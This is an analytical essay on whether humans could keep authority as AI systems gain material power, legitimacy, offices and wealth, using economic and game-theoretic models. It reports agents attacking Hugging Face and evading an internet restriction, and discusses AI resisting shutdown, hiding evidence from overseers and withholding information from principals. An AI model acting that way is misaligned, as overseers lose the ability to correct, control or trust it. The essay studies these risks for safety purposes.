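The opposing view is that legitimacy consists of beliefs, which a skilled persuader can change. Lazar counts changing someone's beliefs as a way of exercising power over them, even by showing them good evidence. An AI could talk to millions of people every day, so its overall influence might last even if the effect of each conversation fades. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research whether repeated conversations maintain or add to the effect. They also point out that the companies that build persuasive AI could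 decide which positions it argues for, in which case the companies might gain the influence instead of the AI.

Legitimacy seems to favour humans most when failures are visible, people have an alternative, and whoever is in charge still needs them. A failure then leads people to take decisions back, which restores some of their power. But AI could gain legitimacy over time. Hume observed that people become attached to their ancient government, and that "Antiquity always begets the opinion of right". If AI systems made routine decisions competently for 50 years, most people would never have known anything else, and AI would have traditional authority in Weber's sense. Nobody would have to be persuaded to accept it, and each decade fewer people would have the experience needed to take the decisions back.

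Hume also thought that legitimacy could keep wealth and political power separate for a long time. He argued that if a country's constitution gives a wealthy class no share in government, the public will not support its attempts to take one. But if the constitution gives that class even a small share, it can gradually extend its authority until its power matches its property. His example was the House of Commons. If he was right, AI systems that controlled a great deal of property might remain politically weak as long as they held no recognised office, and even a minor office could give them a way to gain more power.

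## Offices, ownership and legal status

Hume's warning about minor offices concerns institutional position, meaning an office, legal status or ownership right that gives its holder recognised authority to decide. Nearly all such positions belong to people or to organisations that people run. Humans have a clearer lead over AI here than in any other form of power, and in principle the law could preserve that lead however capable AI became. But the lead would be only formal if the people in these positions approved whatever AI systems recommended.

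### The right to decide and control over decisions

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but the board may do what the top executives want, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. The gap comes from differences in information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she usually won't if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants.

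In their model, a principal and an agent look for a project. The principal finds out what each project would bring with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. If the principal knows, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent knows, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it. If neither knows, nothing happens. The agent therefore in effect decides with probability

(1 − *E*)*e*

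If the principal knows enough to choose 10 per cent of the time (*E* = 0.1) and the agent 90 per cent of the time (*e* = 0.9), the agent decides 81 per cent of the time. If she gave up her right to overrule him, he would decide 90 per cent of the time. Her formal authority matters only in the 9 per cent of cases where both of them know enough to choose. Those cases might still include the most important decisions, if she investigates those decisions most carefully.

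The model also shows how real authority can shift without any change in the rules. The principal has less reason to investigate when her agent is well informed and she trusts him. Suppose each side would gain 1 from its own favourite project, and the agent's favourite gives the principal 0.9. Investigating with effort *E* costs the principal *E*², and investigating with effort *e* costs the agent *e*². Each chooses the effort that is best for them given the other's. The table compares this case with one where the agent is more capable, so the same effort costs him half as much.

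| | Original agent | More capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal decides | 35% | 9% |
| Agent in effect decides | 21% | 83% |
| Nobody acts | 44% | 8% |
| Principal's gain, after her costs | 0.42 | 0.83 |

Both balances are stable, because if one side briefly investigates more or less than usual, both sides' efforts return to their previous levels. As in the ratio model, greater capability moves the balance without making it unstable. The principal loses most of her real authority, but she is about twice as well off, so she has no reason to object. However, she may have misjudged the agent, and if his favourite project really gave her only 0.1, the same arrangement would leave her with about 0.17.

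A capable agent may also prefer to keep his boss ignorant. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains from helping his boss learn about the options only if her favourite project gives him more than a fraction *e* of what he would get from his own. An agent with *e* = 0.9 would therefore stay silent unless her project gave him more than 90 per cent of what his own would. An AI system in this position could keep its boss ignorant without lying, by leaving things out of its reports.

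The principal in this model can safely accept proposals she doesn't understand, because the agent's favourite project never harms her. If an AI system's proposals could be disastrous, people who could not evaluate them would do better to refuse them all. The right to refuse therefore gives power even to someone who knows nothing. But people who frequently refuse proposals fall behind when competitors accept them, and Aguirre expects this pressure to leave people only clicking to approve.

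*Types of Handoff to AIs* compares people in this situation to a child king who trusts his Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind. The draft also describes a committee overseeing a superintelligence. Whenever the members object to a plan, the AI explains why the objection is wrong and they come to agree, so eventually they stop objecting. One commenter adds that a president who makes every decision himself but relies on an AI's briefings may have handed over much the same power. The comparison is optimistic in one respect, because a child king grows up and learns to govern, while the gap between people and AI would probably widen.

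People might still keep control of a few large questions. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that someone can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. A king who leaves taxation to his vizier might still decide that there will be no war, and he would notice if one began. The formula (1 − *E*)*e* would miss this higher-level control if it averaged over all the kingdom's decisions. To keep this kind of control, people would have to choose goals whose success they could check without relying on the AI's account.

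### What the law lets AI own and hold

No country is known to let an AI system own property or hold public office in its own name. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain that under current law AI systems, however capable, have no rights or duties and belong to whoever creates them. An owner can copy, alter or delete a system at will, and the law protects the owner from interference.

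Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting AI personhood or recognising it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or running companies. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", partly to settle who would pay for the damage they caused, but by 2020 it was stating that AI systems have no legal personality.

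A legislature can repeal such laws, and an AI system might not need personhood if it could act through a company, which is already a legal person. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that in some American states someone could set up a company, write rules that require it to do whatever software decides, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Critics reply that many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain period, often 90 days. It would be simpler for the AI to find a human owner who does whatever it recommends. It may not even need such an owner to control cryptocurrency, since whoever has the secret key can spend the coins, regardless of who legally owns them.

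Albania has come closest to giving an AI system a high office. Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's website, where it helped people get official documents. That September, the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister that would make public contracts free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running a virtual minister, but it did not appoint Diella to a ministerial post. Albania's constitution reserves those posts for people who could be elected to parliament.

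Diella had a title but no legal power of its own. It could not vote in cabinet, and its assessment of a contract bid could take legal effect only through Rama or an official. It might still have gained real authority. If the officials who signed the contracts always accepted its ranking of the bids, Diella would in effect choose the winners, unless the people who maintained the software were choosing them by adjusting it. A law requiring a human official to sign would not show whether the official, Diella or the maintainers were making the decision.

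### Stopping and supervising AI in 2026

Formal authority over AI can fail when its holder does not know what the AI is doing. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had the right to stop its agents throughout. But according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it discovered only on 20 July that they were probably responsible, after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

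Once OpenAI knew, it used its authority several times. It paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and, the Press Trust of India reported, said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Later that month, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

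Aghion and Tirole call this kind of arrangement contingent delegation. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can stop it afterwards but loses something by doing so. If stopping it loses her 5, she will reverse a decision that would lose her 8 but put up with one that would lose her 3. A company can manage a few weeks without training. If hospitals, banks and armies depended on the model, stopping it would do far more harm, and people would have to put up with worse decisions before it was worth using their right to stop it.

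In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figures depend partly on how Claude rated its own work.

The rise is very fast, but Claude does this work under human supervision, so the rise does not show that Claude has real authority over a quarter of the research. We can learn something from the measure about *e*, how often the AI knows enough to direct the work, but very little about *E*, how often a supervisor knows enough to overrule it. If supervisors understood 90 per cent of the decisions Claude made in the work it leads, its real authority would cover at most 10 per cent of those decisions, but it could cover up to 90 per cent if they understood only 10 per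 cent. It would be better to count how often supervisors changed something important, and to test whether they noticed errors planted in the work.

None of this is strong evidence about superintelligence. Salib and Goldstein class today's systems as low-power, meaning that people can reliably control them however much their goals conflict with human ones. The attack on Hugging Face shows that this control can lapse for days, but once OpenAI found out, the agents could not prevent it from pausing the work. A superintelligence might anticipate a pause and hide the evidence that would prompt it, or persuade the company that stopping was unnecessary. The pauses are better evidence about people, because they show that a company in a fierce race will sometimes give up time and revenue when it sees a clear danger. The tipping argument, in which competitors hand over one decision after another, would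 not predict this. The pauses do not show how a company would respond to a danger it could not see, or to one that its most profitable AI system advised it to ignore.

### The conflict game

Salib and Goldstein think humans' legal monopoly could itself cause a war. Their argument concerns AI systems that have goals people don't share, can reason strategically and are roughly as capable as humans, within wide margins. Such a system might defeat humanity but could not be sure of doing so. Its owner has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, since a system that shares 80 per cent of the owner's goals is worth more than one that shares 40 per cent. The AI has good reason to resist, because either would stop it from achieving its goals. Governments would side with the owner, so the AI has to treat them as opponents too.

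The model treats humanity and AI as two players. Each can either attack the other, by trying to disempower it permanently, or ignore it and pursue its own goals. Shutting down or retraining the AI counts as an attack by humans. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

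Humans and the AI each gain more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 from peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down and has nothing more to lose.

The dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein assume, among other things, that it is better to strike than to be struck. If humans could retaliate after an attack, as in the earlier example of deterrence, attacking a peaceful opponent might be worth less than peace. Each side would then attack only if it expected the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are possible and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

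A promise not to delete AI systems is a fragile solution. Suppose a law against deletion raises the payoff of an AI that obeys its exploitative owners from 0 to 1,500, and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. Humans then prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, and the AI prefers obeying to fighting. But no such law would work if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to stop it from fighting back, which would leave them at most 2,999, and they could get 3,000 by leaving it alone. If they left it alone, the AI would attack. AI systems might also doubt that people would keep a promise that costs them money.

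### Why contracts and property might change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, which companies already have. Humans and AIs could then make many small contracts that courts could enforce. For example, an AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. The two sides could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it, or nobody left to sue.

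In the model, each trade gives both sides 3 units, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. An attack could gain one side 5,000 units, but it can succeed only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001 units, more than it could have gained by attacking. The rights to own property and to sue are meant to protect these gains, since a contract is worth little to an AI whose owner can confiscate the payment.

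The argument has some support from research on conflict between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities that found less violence today between Hindus and Muslims where the two groups had historically traded. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, neither group could expect to do without the other forever or to become thousands of times more capable.

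Trade makes peace possible in the model, but it does not make attacking irrational. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack, since it gets 1,000 instead of 0. Mutual attack therefore remains an equilibrium, and each side has to judge how likely the other is to keep the peace. If *T* is the total value of future trade to each side, refraining from attack is the better choice only when the probability that the other side will also refrain is greater than

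1,000 / (*T* − 4,000)

If trade is worth 5,001, a side has to be 99.9 per cent sure that the other intends peace. If trade is worth 6,000, a probability above 50 per cent is enough, and at 14,000, 10 per cent is enough. Peace is a stable equilibrium here, but when trade is worth only slightly more than conquest, a small doubt can lead to war. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help by giving everyone a shared expectation of what others will do.

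Trade also has to be likely to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value that people place on later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance after each trade that trading will end, perhaps because the AI no longer needs anything from people. The expected number of trades is then 1,000. At 3 units per trade, their expected value is 3,000, so attacking is better from the start. For trading to be better, the chance of an ending has to be below 0.06 per cent, though larger gains per trade would raise this limit.

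The model also gives an attacker 5,000 in total no matter when it attacks. In reality, the attacker could keep what it had already earned and seize what the other side had earned too. After 1,667 trades, both sides would be richer, so there would be more to steal. At any moment, an AI's incentive to stay peaceful comes from future trade rather than past trade.

Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that AI and people will continue to trade, but how much they trade depends on which resource limits the AI. If AI is short of chips, it can gain by paying people to look after its servers, because people do not need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people use up the resource it most needs, and it would have strong reason to take the power supply and let them starve. This is the problem of overlapping niches again. A contract cannot solve it, because a right to sue the AI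 for the electricity would protect people only if someone could enforce the judgment.

### Whether rights would let AI accumulate power

One objection to letting AI systems own property is that they could use it to become more dangerous. They could buy chips, hire people and pay for better lawyers than their opponents have. If AI systems began with 1 per cent of all property, and their holdings grew by 20 per cent a year while people's grew by 3 per cent, they would own half of everything after about 30 years without stealing anything or breaking a contract. By then, an AI might no longer consider a war against people risky.

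Salib and Goldstein reply that, where the rights make any difference, their expected effect is beneficial. They also argue that ownership makes AI systems punishable, because an AI that owns a data centre can lose it in a fine, while one that has nothing and expects deletion cannot be deterred. Legislators could then forbid AI systems to commit fraud or violence, or even to increase their own power, and courts could penalise violations.

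They would withhold some rights from AI systems. An AI with a right to reproduce could make millions of copies of itself, and one with a right to improve itself might suddenly become strong enough to win a war. Broad privacy rights could let an AI develop new abilities in secret. They make no strong prediction about the right to vote, but they point out that foreign companies can make enforceable contracts without voting, and that governments rarely tax these companies so heavily that their contract rights become worthless. Hume's warning about minor offices is a good reason to keep AI systems in the same position as foreign companies.

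These limits would be hard to maintain once AI systems could own property. A system that was not allowed to copy itself might buy a company that trains similar systems, or lend money to one. Regulators could forbid such deals too, but they would have to recognise what each deal was for, and they might rely on AI advisers for that. People would still have the formal authority to refuse a deal, but the AI would have real authority over it whenever people could not understand it.

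The comparison with companies also overlooks that a company can act only through people, at least for now. A court can send its directors to prison or order its bank to freeze its accounts. An AI system that ran its own factories would have no directors to imprison and no employees who might refuse to break the law. Fines would deter it as long as human institutions could collect them. In the model, that ability is fixed, just as governance is in Chakraborty's stability proof, but an AI that grew rich enough could try to weaken it. The rights might therefore keep the peace while AI systems were moderately powerful, but also make it easier for them to become more powerful.

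## Whether one form of power can be turned into the others

Conversion is the use of one form of power to obtain another, at some rate and with some loss. An AI system that used its property to weaken the courts would be an example. Conversion gives defenders of the tipping argument their best reply to multidimensional models. They can argue that an AI system could use its capability to gain wealth, its wealth to gain influence, and its influence to change the rules about who may own and decide what, and that the new rules would then bring it more wealth.

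In the island example, how easily Birch can turn machines into council seats depends on how many machines each council member demands for switching sides. Birch has ten machines and three of the ten council seats, and Alder has five machines and seven seats. Suppose Birch builds five spare machines a year, and any of Alder's council members will switch for five machines. After three years Birch has six seats, which is a majority, and it can vote to confiscate Alder's machines. If each member demands 50 machines, Birch needs 30 years, which gives Alder time to notice and respond. If no member will switch for any number of machines, building more gains Birch no seats.

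### How easily power changes form

A resource is fungible to the extent that its owner can readily exchange it or put it to other uses. Money is the standard example, and some political theorists of the 1960s thought power worked much the same way. In *Money and Power* (1971), the political scientist David Baldwin argues that politics has nothing like money. People accept money in exchange for almost anything and state all prices in it. Without it, people in an economy with 500,000 goods would have to price each one in terms of the other 499,999. Baldwin thinks political exchange is still much closer to barter.

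Baldwin finds that the closest equivalent to money in politics is the symbols of legitimate authority, such as titles, badges and votes. Each works only in a narrow setting, so a police officer's badge lets her stop a car but not set a tax. He suspects that these limits, though inefficient, protect people. In a totalitarian state, membership of the ruling party can bring power at home, in shops and on the street, while constitutional governments restrict each office to its own area.

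Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), argues that political power is harder to convert than economic resources. The owner of an oil field can easily exchange it for a factory, but a government that can deter a nuclear attack will find it much harder to turn that ability into leadership of the developing countries. Some resources become liabilities when used for a different purpose. For example, a candidate for mayor who threatened voters with nuclear weapons would lose.

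Baldwin considers two explanations for why countries with great resources so often fail to get their way. They may use their resources badly, or their resources may suit a different task, as a strong hand at bridge can be a weak one at poker. He prefers the second. If he is right, greater skill would not remove the main obstacle to conversion, although a very capable AI might choose its contests better or collect the resources each one required.

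His ranking of resources is less comforting for humans. He expects money, time, information, and a reputation for credible threats and promises to be useful in the widest range of situations. AI systems that thought faster, knew more and earned more than people would lead in at least the first three. He also cites the 1973 Arab oil embargo's effect on American foreign policy as evidence that power is not very fungible, because American strength in other areas did not prevent it. But in the same case, Arab governments converted control of oil into diplomatic influence. Power may be hard to convert in general but easy to convert in a few ways, and a party that wanted control might need only one of them.

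The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu studied how families convert one kind of advantage into another. He distinguished economic capital, such as money and property, cultural capital, such as knowledge and qualifications, and social capital, meaning useful connections. He thought cultural and social capital ultimately came from economic capital, but that obtaining them took time and effort as well as money. A family that wants educated children has to keep them out of work for years. Someone who may need a favour has to cultivate a friendship long beforehand, because an obvious payment doesn't produce gratitude.

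AI could make these conversions with less time and effort. It could give patient attention to millions of people at once, and copying a trained system takes far less time than educating a child. It might still have to hide what it was doing, since people who learned that a companion had befriended them for their votes would probably feel used. Bourdieu also observed that when a society stops families from handing down privilege directly, they turn to less visible routes, such as schooling, even though more of the privilege is lost that way. Banning one kind of conversion can therefore slow the transfer of power without ending it.

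### Blocked exchanges

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that domination is a greater threat to a just society than inequality. On his account, domination occurs when an advantage in one part of life brings advantages in the others, as when wealth turns into political power. He does not object to an entrepreneur getting rich by selling people what they want, as long as the money does not buy her control over them.

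Walzer uses the term "blocked exchanges" for things that money should not buy. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a blogger's summary of his chapter on money, lists many of them, including votes, officials' decisions, political offices, criminal justice, exemption from military service, human beings, prizes and friendship. Friendship needs little protection from sale, because someone who pays for a friend does not get one. But the law has to forbid the sale of officials' decisions, because a bribed official's signature is as effective as an honest one.

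If all such blocks held, AI could own most of the world's wealth while humans kept political authority. But Walzer's theory is about which exchanges a society should prevent, and he himself worries that powerful business people will bend officials to their will. The theory doesn't cover how well the blocks would work against a richer and more capable party, or how many violations humans could survive.

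### A model of conversion

A small model helps with the question of leakage. Suppose AI already holds all material power, meaning the factories, the energy supply and the weapons. Let *y* be AI's share of authority, which here means the accepted right to make decisions that others carry out. Humans hold the rest, 1 − *y*. AI's share changes according to

d*y*/d*t* = (1 − *y*)(*k* − *ry*)

The number *k* is the rate at which AI converts material power into authority. The number *r* is the rate at which humans renew their own authority, for instance by holding elections, training new officials and taking back decisions they had delegated. Multiplying out the brackets gives two opposing flows. AI gains *k*(1 − *y*), because it can win only the authority that humans still have. Humans regain *ry*(1 − *y*), which depends on how much authority AI holds and how much humans still have to reclaim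 it with.

If *k* is less than *r*, AI's share settles at *k*/*r*. Otherwise it approaches 100 per cent. The table uses *r* = 0.4 per year and starts with humans holding all authority.

| Conversion rate, *k* | AI's share after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 24% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 54% | 65% | 72% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 90% | 97% | 100% |

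With *k* = 0.1, humans permanently keep three-quarters of all authority, even though AI holds every factory and weapon. This balance is stable because humans win back authority faster than they lose it whenever AI's share rises above 25 per cent. With *k* = 0.5, AI always gains authority faster than humans recover it, so authority follows material power and a scalar model would have predicted the outcome just as well. All three worlds have two forms of power, but they end differently because their conversion rates differ.

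Humans could protect themselves by slowing conversion or by speeding up renewal. When *k* is 0.3, either halving *k* or doubling *r* reduces AI's long-run share from 75 to 37.5 per cent. But if AI kept getting better at conversion, humans would eventually have no stable share. If *k* starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.01 a year, this happens after 30 years, when *k* reaches *r*. In the ratio model with weak feedback, by contrast, the human share became very small but never disappeared.

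The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured *k* or *r*. The model also assumes that authority has a fixed total. Baldwin, discussing zero-sum power, gives a counterexample in which Robinson Crusoe handcuffs himself to Friday and each gains power over the other's movements. The model further assumes that all humans act together, that AI wants authority, and that people who own no food or energy can go on running elections.

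The model also assumes that humans can never use their authority to obtain material power, which is too pessimistic because real governments tax and confiscate property. Treating *r* as fixed is too optimistic, because people who had lost most of their authority might also be worse at renewing it.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect that renewal would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could permanently lose influence over civilisation without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI system trying to seize power. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to work at all. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more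 than the deliberate steering, and that people underestimate it because no society has ever been without it.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Companies therefore pay people to make things that people want to buy. If AI replaced most workers, their wages would by default go to others, and companies would shift production towards what those recipients wanted. Kulveit and colleagues, like Aguirre, expect competition to push companies to replace workers. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would leave employers with even less choice but to use AI.

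Culture depends on people in a different way, because ideas have always needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruined the communities that held it therefore tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and discuss ideas, so they might keep a harmful one going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mostly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and these became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

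States have also depended on people, as taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, like Binder, think this has made governments more accountable, and they add that it encouraged governments to educate their citizens and give them political rights. AI could supply the revenue, surveillance and force, and it could also draft and interpret laws that few people could follow.

Their closest real example, like Binder's, is the rentier state, whose government gets most of its income from oil or other outside sources. Because the government doesn't need to tax its citizens, they take less part in politics, and it can pay the army and other powerful groups to stay loyal.

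The comparison understates the danger in one way, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials. But oil income does not always free a government from its citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Institutions built while a state depended on its people may outlast some of that dependence. Norway is only a partial test, though, because its people still work and pay high taxes.

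### Relative and absolute losses

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but lose influence over the larger system, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer, but AI makes most decisions about spending and investment | People cannot afford land, energy or other necessities |
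| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins of a culture that AI mostly produces | AI manipulates people, or produces a culture that means nothing to them |
| State | People still vote, but politicians rely on AI to write and carry out the laws | The state treats people as a threat or an inconvenience |

Their example of relative disempowerment is the Indigenous peoples of North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, but their cultures have little influence in the countries that now surround them. The example shows that a culture can be both lively and marginal. It is weaker evidence that a people could become marginal without suffering much, because these peoples first lost most of their land and a large part of their population.

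One of the two kinds of loss need not lead to the other, although a scalar model based on shares would treat them as stages of the same decline. People with a small share of an enormous economy would be in danger mainly if AI could outbid them for land and energy, or change the rules that protect their property.

### How a loss spreads

The economy, culture and the state can keep each other in check. Governments regulate companies, for example, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their wealth to influence both lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking. Companies can also buy media outlets, governments can decide what schools teach, and public disapproval can leave an industry unable to recruit.

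Attempts to repair one system can weaken another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People can now buy food, but they depend on the government's payments, and the government has less reason to listen to them because it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden".

The conversion model can include this kind of spread if renewal weakens as humans lose authority. Suppose *r* is 0.4 when humans hold all authority and falls in proportion to their share, so that it is 0.2 when they hold half. Humans can then keep a stable share only if *k* is below 0.1, instead of below 0.4 as before. If *k* is 0.09, AI's share settles at about 34 per cent, but a new knife-edge appears at about 66 per cent. Humans would recover from a small loss, but if an emergency led them to hand 70 per cent of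 all authority to AI, they would go on to lose the rest, even if the emergency soon ended and the rate of conversion never changed.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for such thresholds by measuring AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because companies and countries have more reason to evade a limit when the activity it prevents is more valuable. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

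### Who would own what AI produces

Some critics of the argument expect power to end up with a few humans, not with AI. Most shareholders today know little about what their companies do, but they still receive the profits and can spend them as they like. If people owned the companies that AI ran, they could benefit in the same way. Politicians would also have an easy campaign issue if voters were going hungry while the economy built ever more data centres. The critics ask for a believable story in which shareholders, voters and even corrupt politicians all lose at once.

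The critics' argument depends on three conditions: developers can stop AI systems from lying about anything serious, no powerful country gives AI strong property rights before people can trust it, and no war breaks out that threatens humanity's survival. They accept that if one of these conditions failed, the feedback Kulveit and colleagues describe would make it hard to restore.

Defenders of the argument answer that companies can do great harm without lying, by pursuing profit very effectively. A chief executive who noticed the harm could stop her own company but not its competitors. They also think competition would give AI real authority even without legal rights.

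Another reply is that ownership may not preserve power when the economy is growing quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. But the landowners lost power mainly because they owned the old sources of wealth while other people owned the factories. The example is therefore a clearer warning to people who own only houses and farms than to people who own shares in AI companies. Many landed families also stayed rich for generations, so their loss was mostly relative.

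Whether owners can turn their legal rights into goods they can use depends largely on whether they could still replace the managers. A shareholder who understands nothing about her company has real power if she can receive a dividend and buy food with it. Suppose the AI managers decide to reinvest all the profits for the next century. If she and the other shareholders can dismiss them, or a court will order them to pay a dividend, she can still turn her legal right into food. If every possible replacement is a system that would make the same choice, and the court follows the advice of similar systems, she can't use her share of the company's vast fortune.

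Even if the critics are right, most people might have little power. Suppose 1 per cent of the population owned every AI company and nobody else could earn a wage. In a model with only two sides, humans and AI, humans would own everything, even though 99 per cent of them depended on the owners' generosity or on a government that no longer needed them.

### Barriers that held and barriers that failed

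Societies have often tried to stop people from converting one form of power into another. In eighteenth-century Britain, parliamentary candidates openly bought votes with money and drink. Voters declared their choices in public, so candidates could check that the people they had paid voted for them. Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872 and strict limits on campaign spending in 1883, and bribery declined. The secret ballot discouraged bribery even when voters were willing to take the money, because they could then vote as they pleased without the candidate knowing.

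An AI system that could work out from people's messages and habits how they had voted might make votes worth buying again. But it might not need to buy any, since it could lawfully try to persuade voters, and experiments suggest it would be good at this.

Bans on selling offices have failed when the people responsible for enforcing them needed the buyers' money. The French monarchy sold judgeships and financial posts for centuries, largely to pay for wars. From 1604, officials could pay an annual fee for the right to pass their posts to their heirs. The practice ended only when the new National Assembly abolished it after the revolution of 1789. A government that depended on AI companies for most of its revenue could be in much the same position, and might sell them influence over policy without calling it a sale.

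Armies are harder to control because they can take by force what they are not allowed to buy. Roman law barred generals from bringing their troops into the city, but soldiers came to rely on their commanders for land and plunder, and in 88 BC Sulla led his army into Rome. In AD 193 the imperial guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned his throne to a rich senator, Didius Julianus, who commanded very little obedience and lasted about nine weeks. This fits Baldwin's view that money does not readily become authority. But when the conversion failed, power did not return to the citizens and instead went to Septimius Severus, a general who had marched on Rome with his army.

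Civilian control has been much stronger in some modern states. In 1951 President Harry Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur, a popular general who was commanding American and allied forces in the Korean War, and MacArthur complied. In February 1981, Spanish officers stormed parliament and held its members hostage, but most of the army stayed in its barracks after the king ordered it to defend the constitution. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs thousands of soldiers to follow him. If machines replaced the soldiers, as they replaced officials in the earlier example, this barrier to a coup would depend on whoever controlled the software.

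The small, rich states of the Persian Gulf show that a group can do nearly all the work without gaining authority. In Qatar, foreigners hold more than nine-tenths of the jobs, but they cannot vote, and the government can deport them. Humans might likewise keep authority over AI systems that ran the whole economy. But the Qatari government controls the police and the borders, and the foreign workers are no more capable than the citizens. If AI systems ran the police, humans would be relying on AI to stop AI from gaining authority.

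In all these cases, a barrier lasted only while someone who wanted it could detect violations and had enough power to stop them. A far more capable party could try to weaken the enforcers, but it might do better to stay within the rules, where it would not risk being caught. If investigators caught only one illegal deal in five, the chance of completing 20 unnoticed would be about 1 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues cite the observation that American companies have the right to fund political activity, so an AI that ran a company could influence elections without a vote or any legal status of its own. Legislators could close this route, but they would have to recognise each new one and agree to close it while the money was already influencing them.

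Barriers that make a conversion unreliable, such as the secret ballot, may last longer than bans that require officials to recognise each forbidden deal. In ancient Athens, officials also assigned jurors to cases by lot on the morning of the trial, so nobody knew in advance whom to bribe. Such barriers could hinder even a far more capable party if people still ran the lottery and counted the ballots, and if the party could not persuade the jurors once the trial began.
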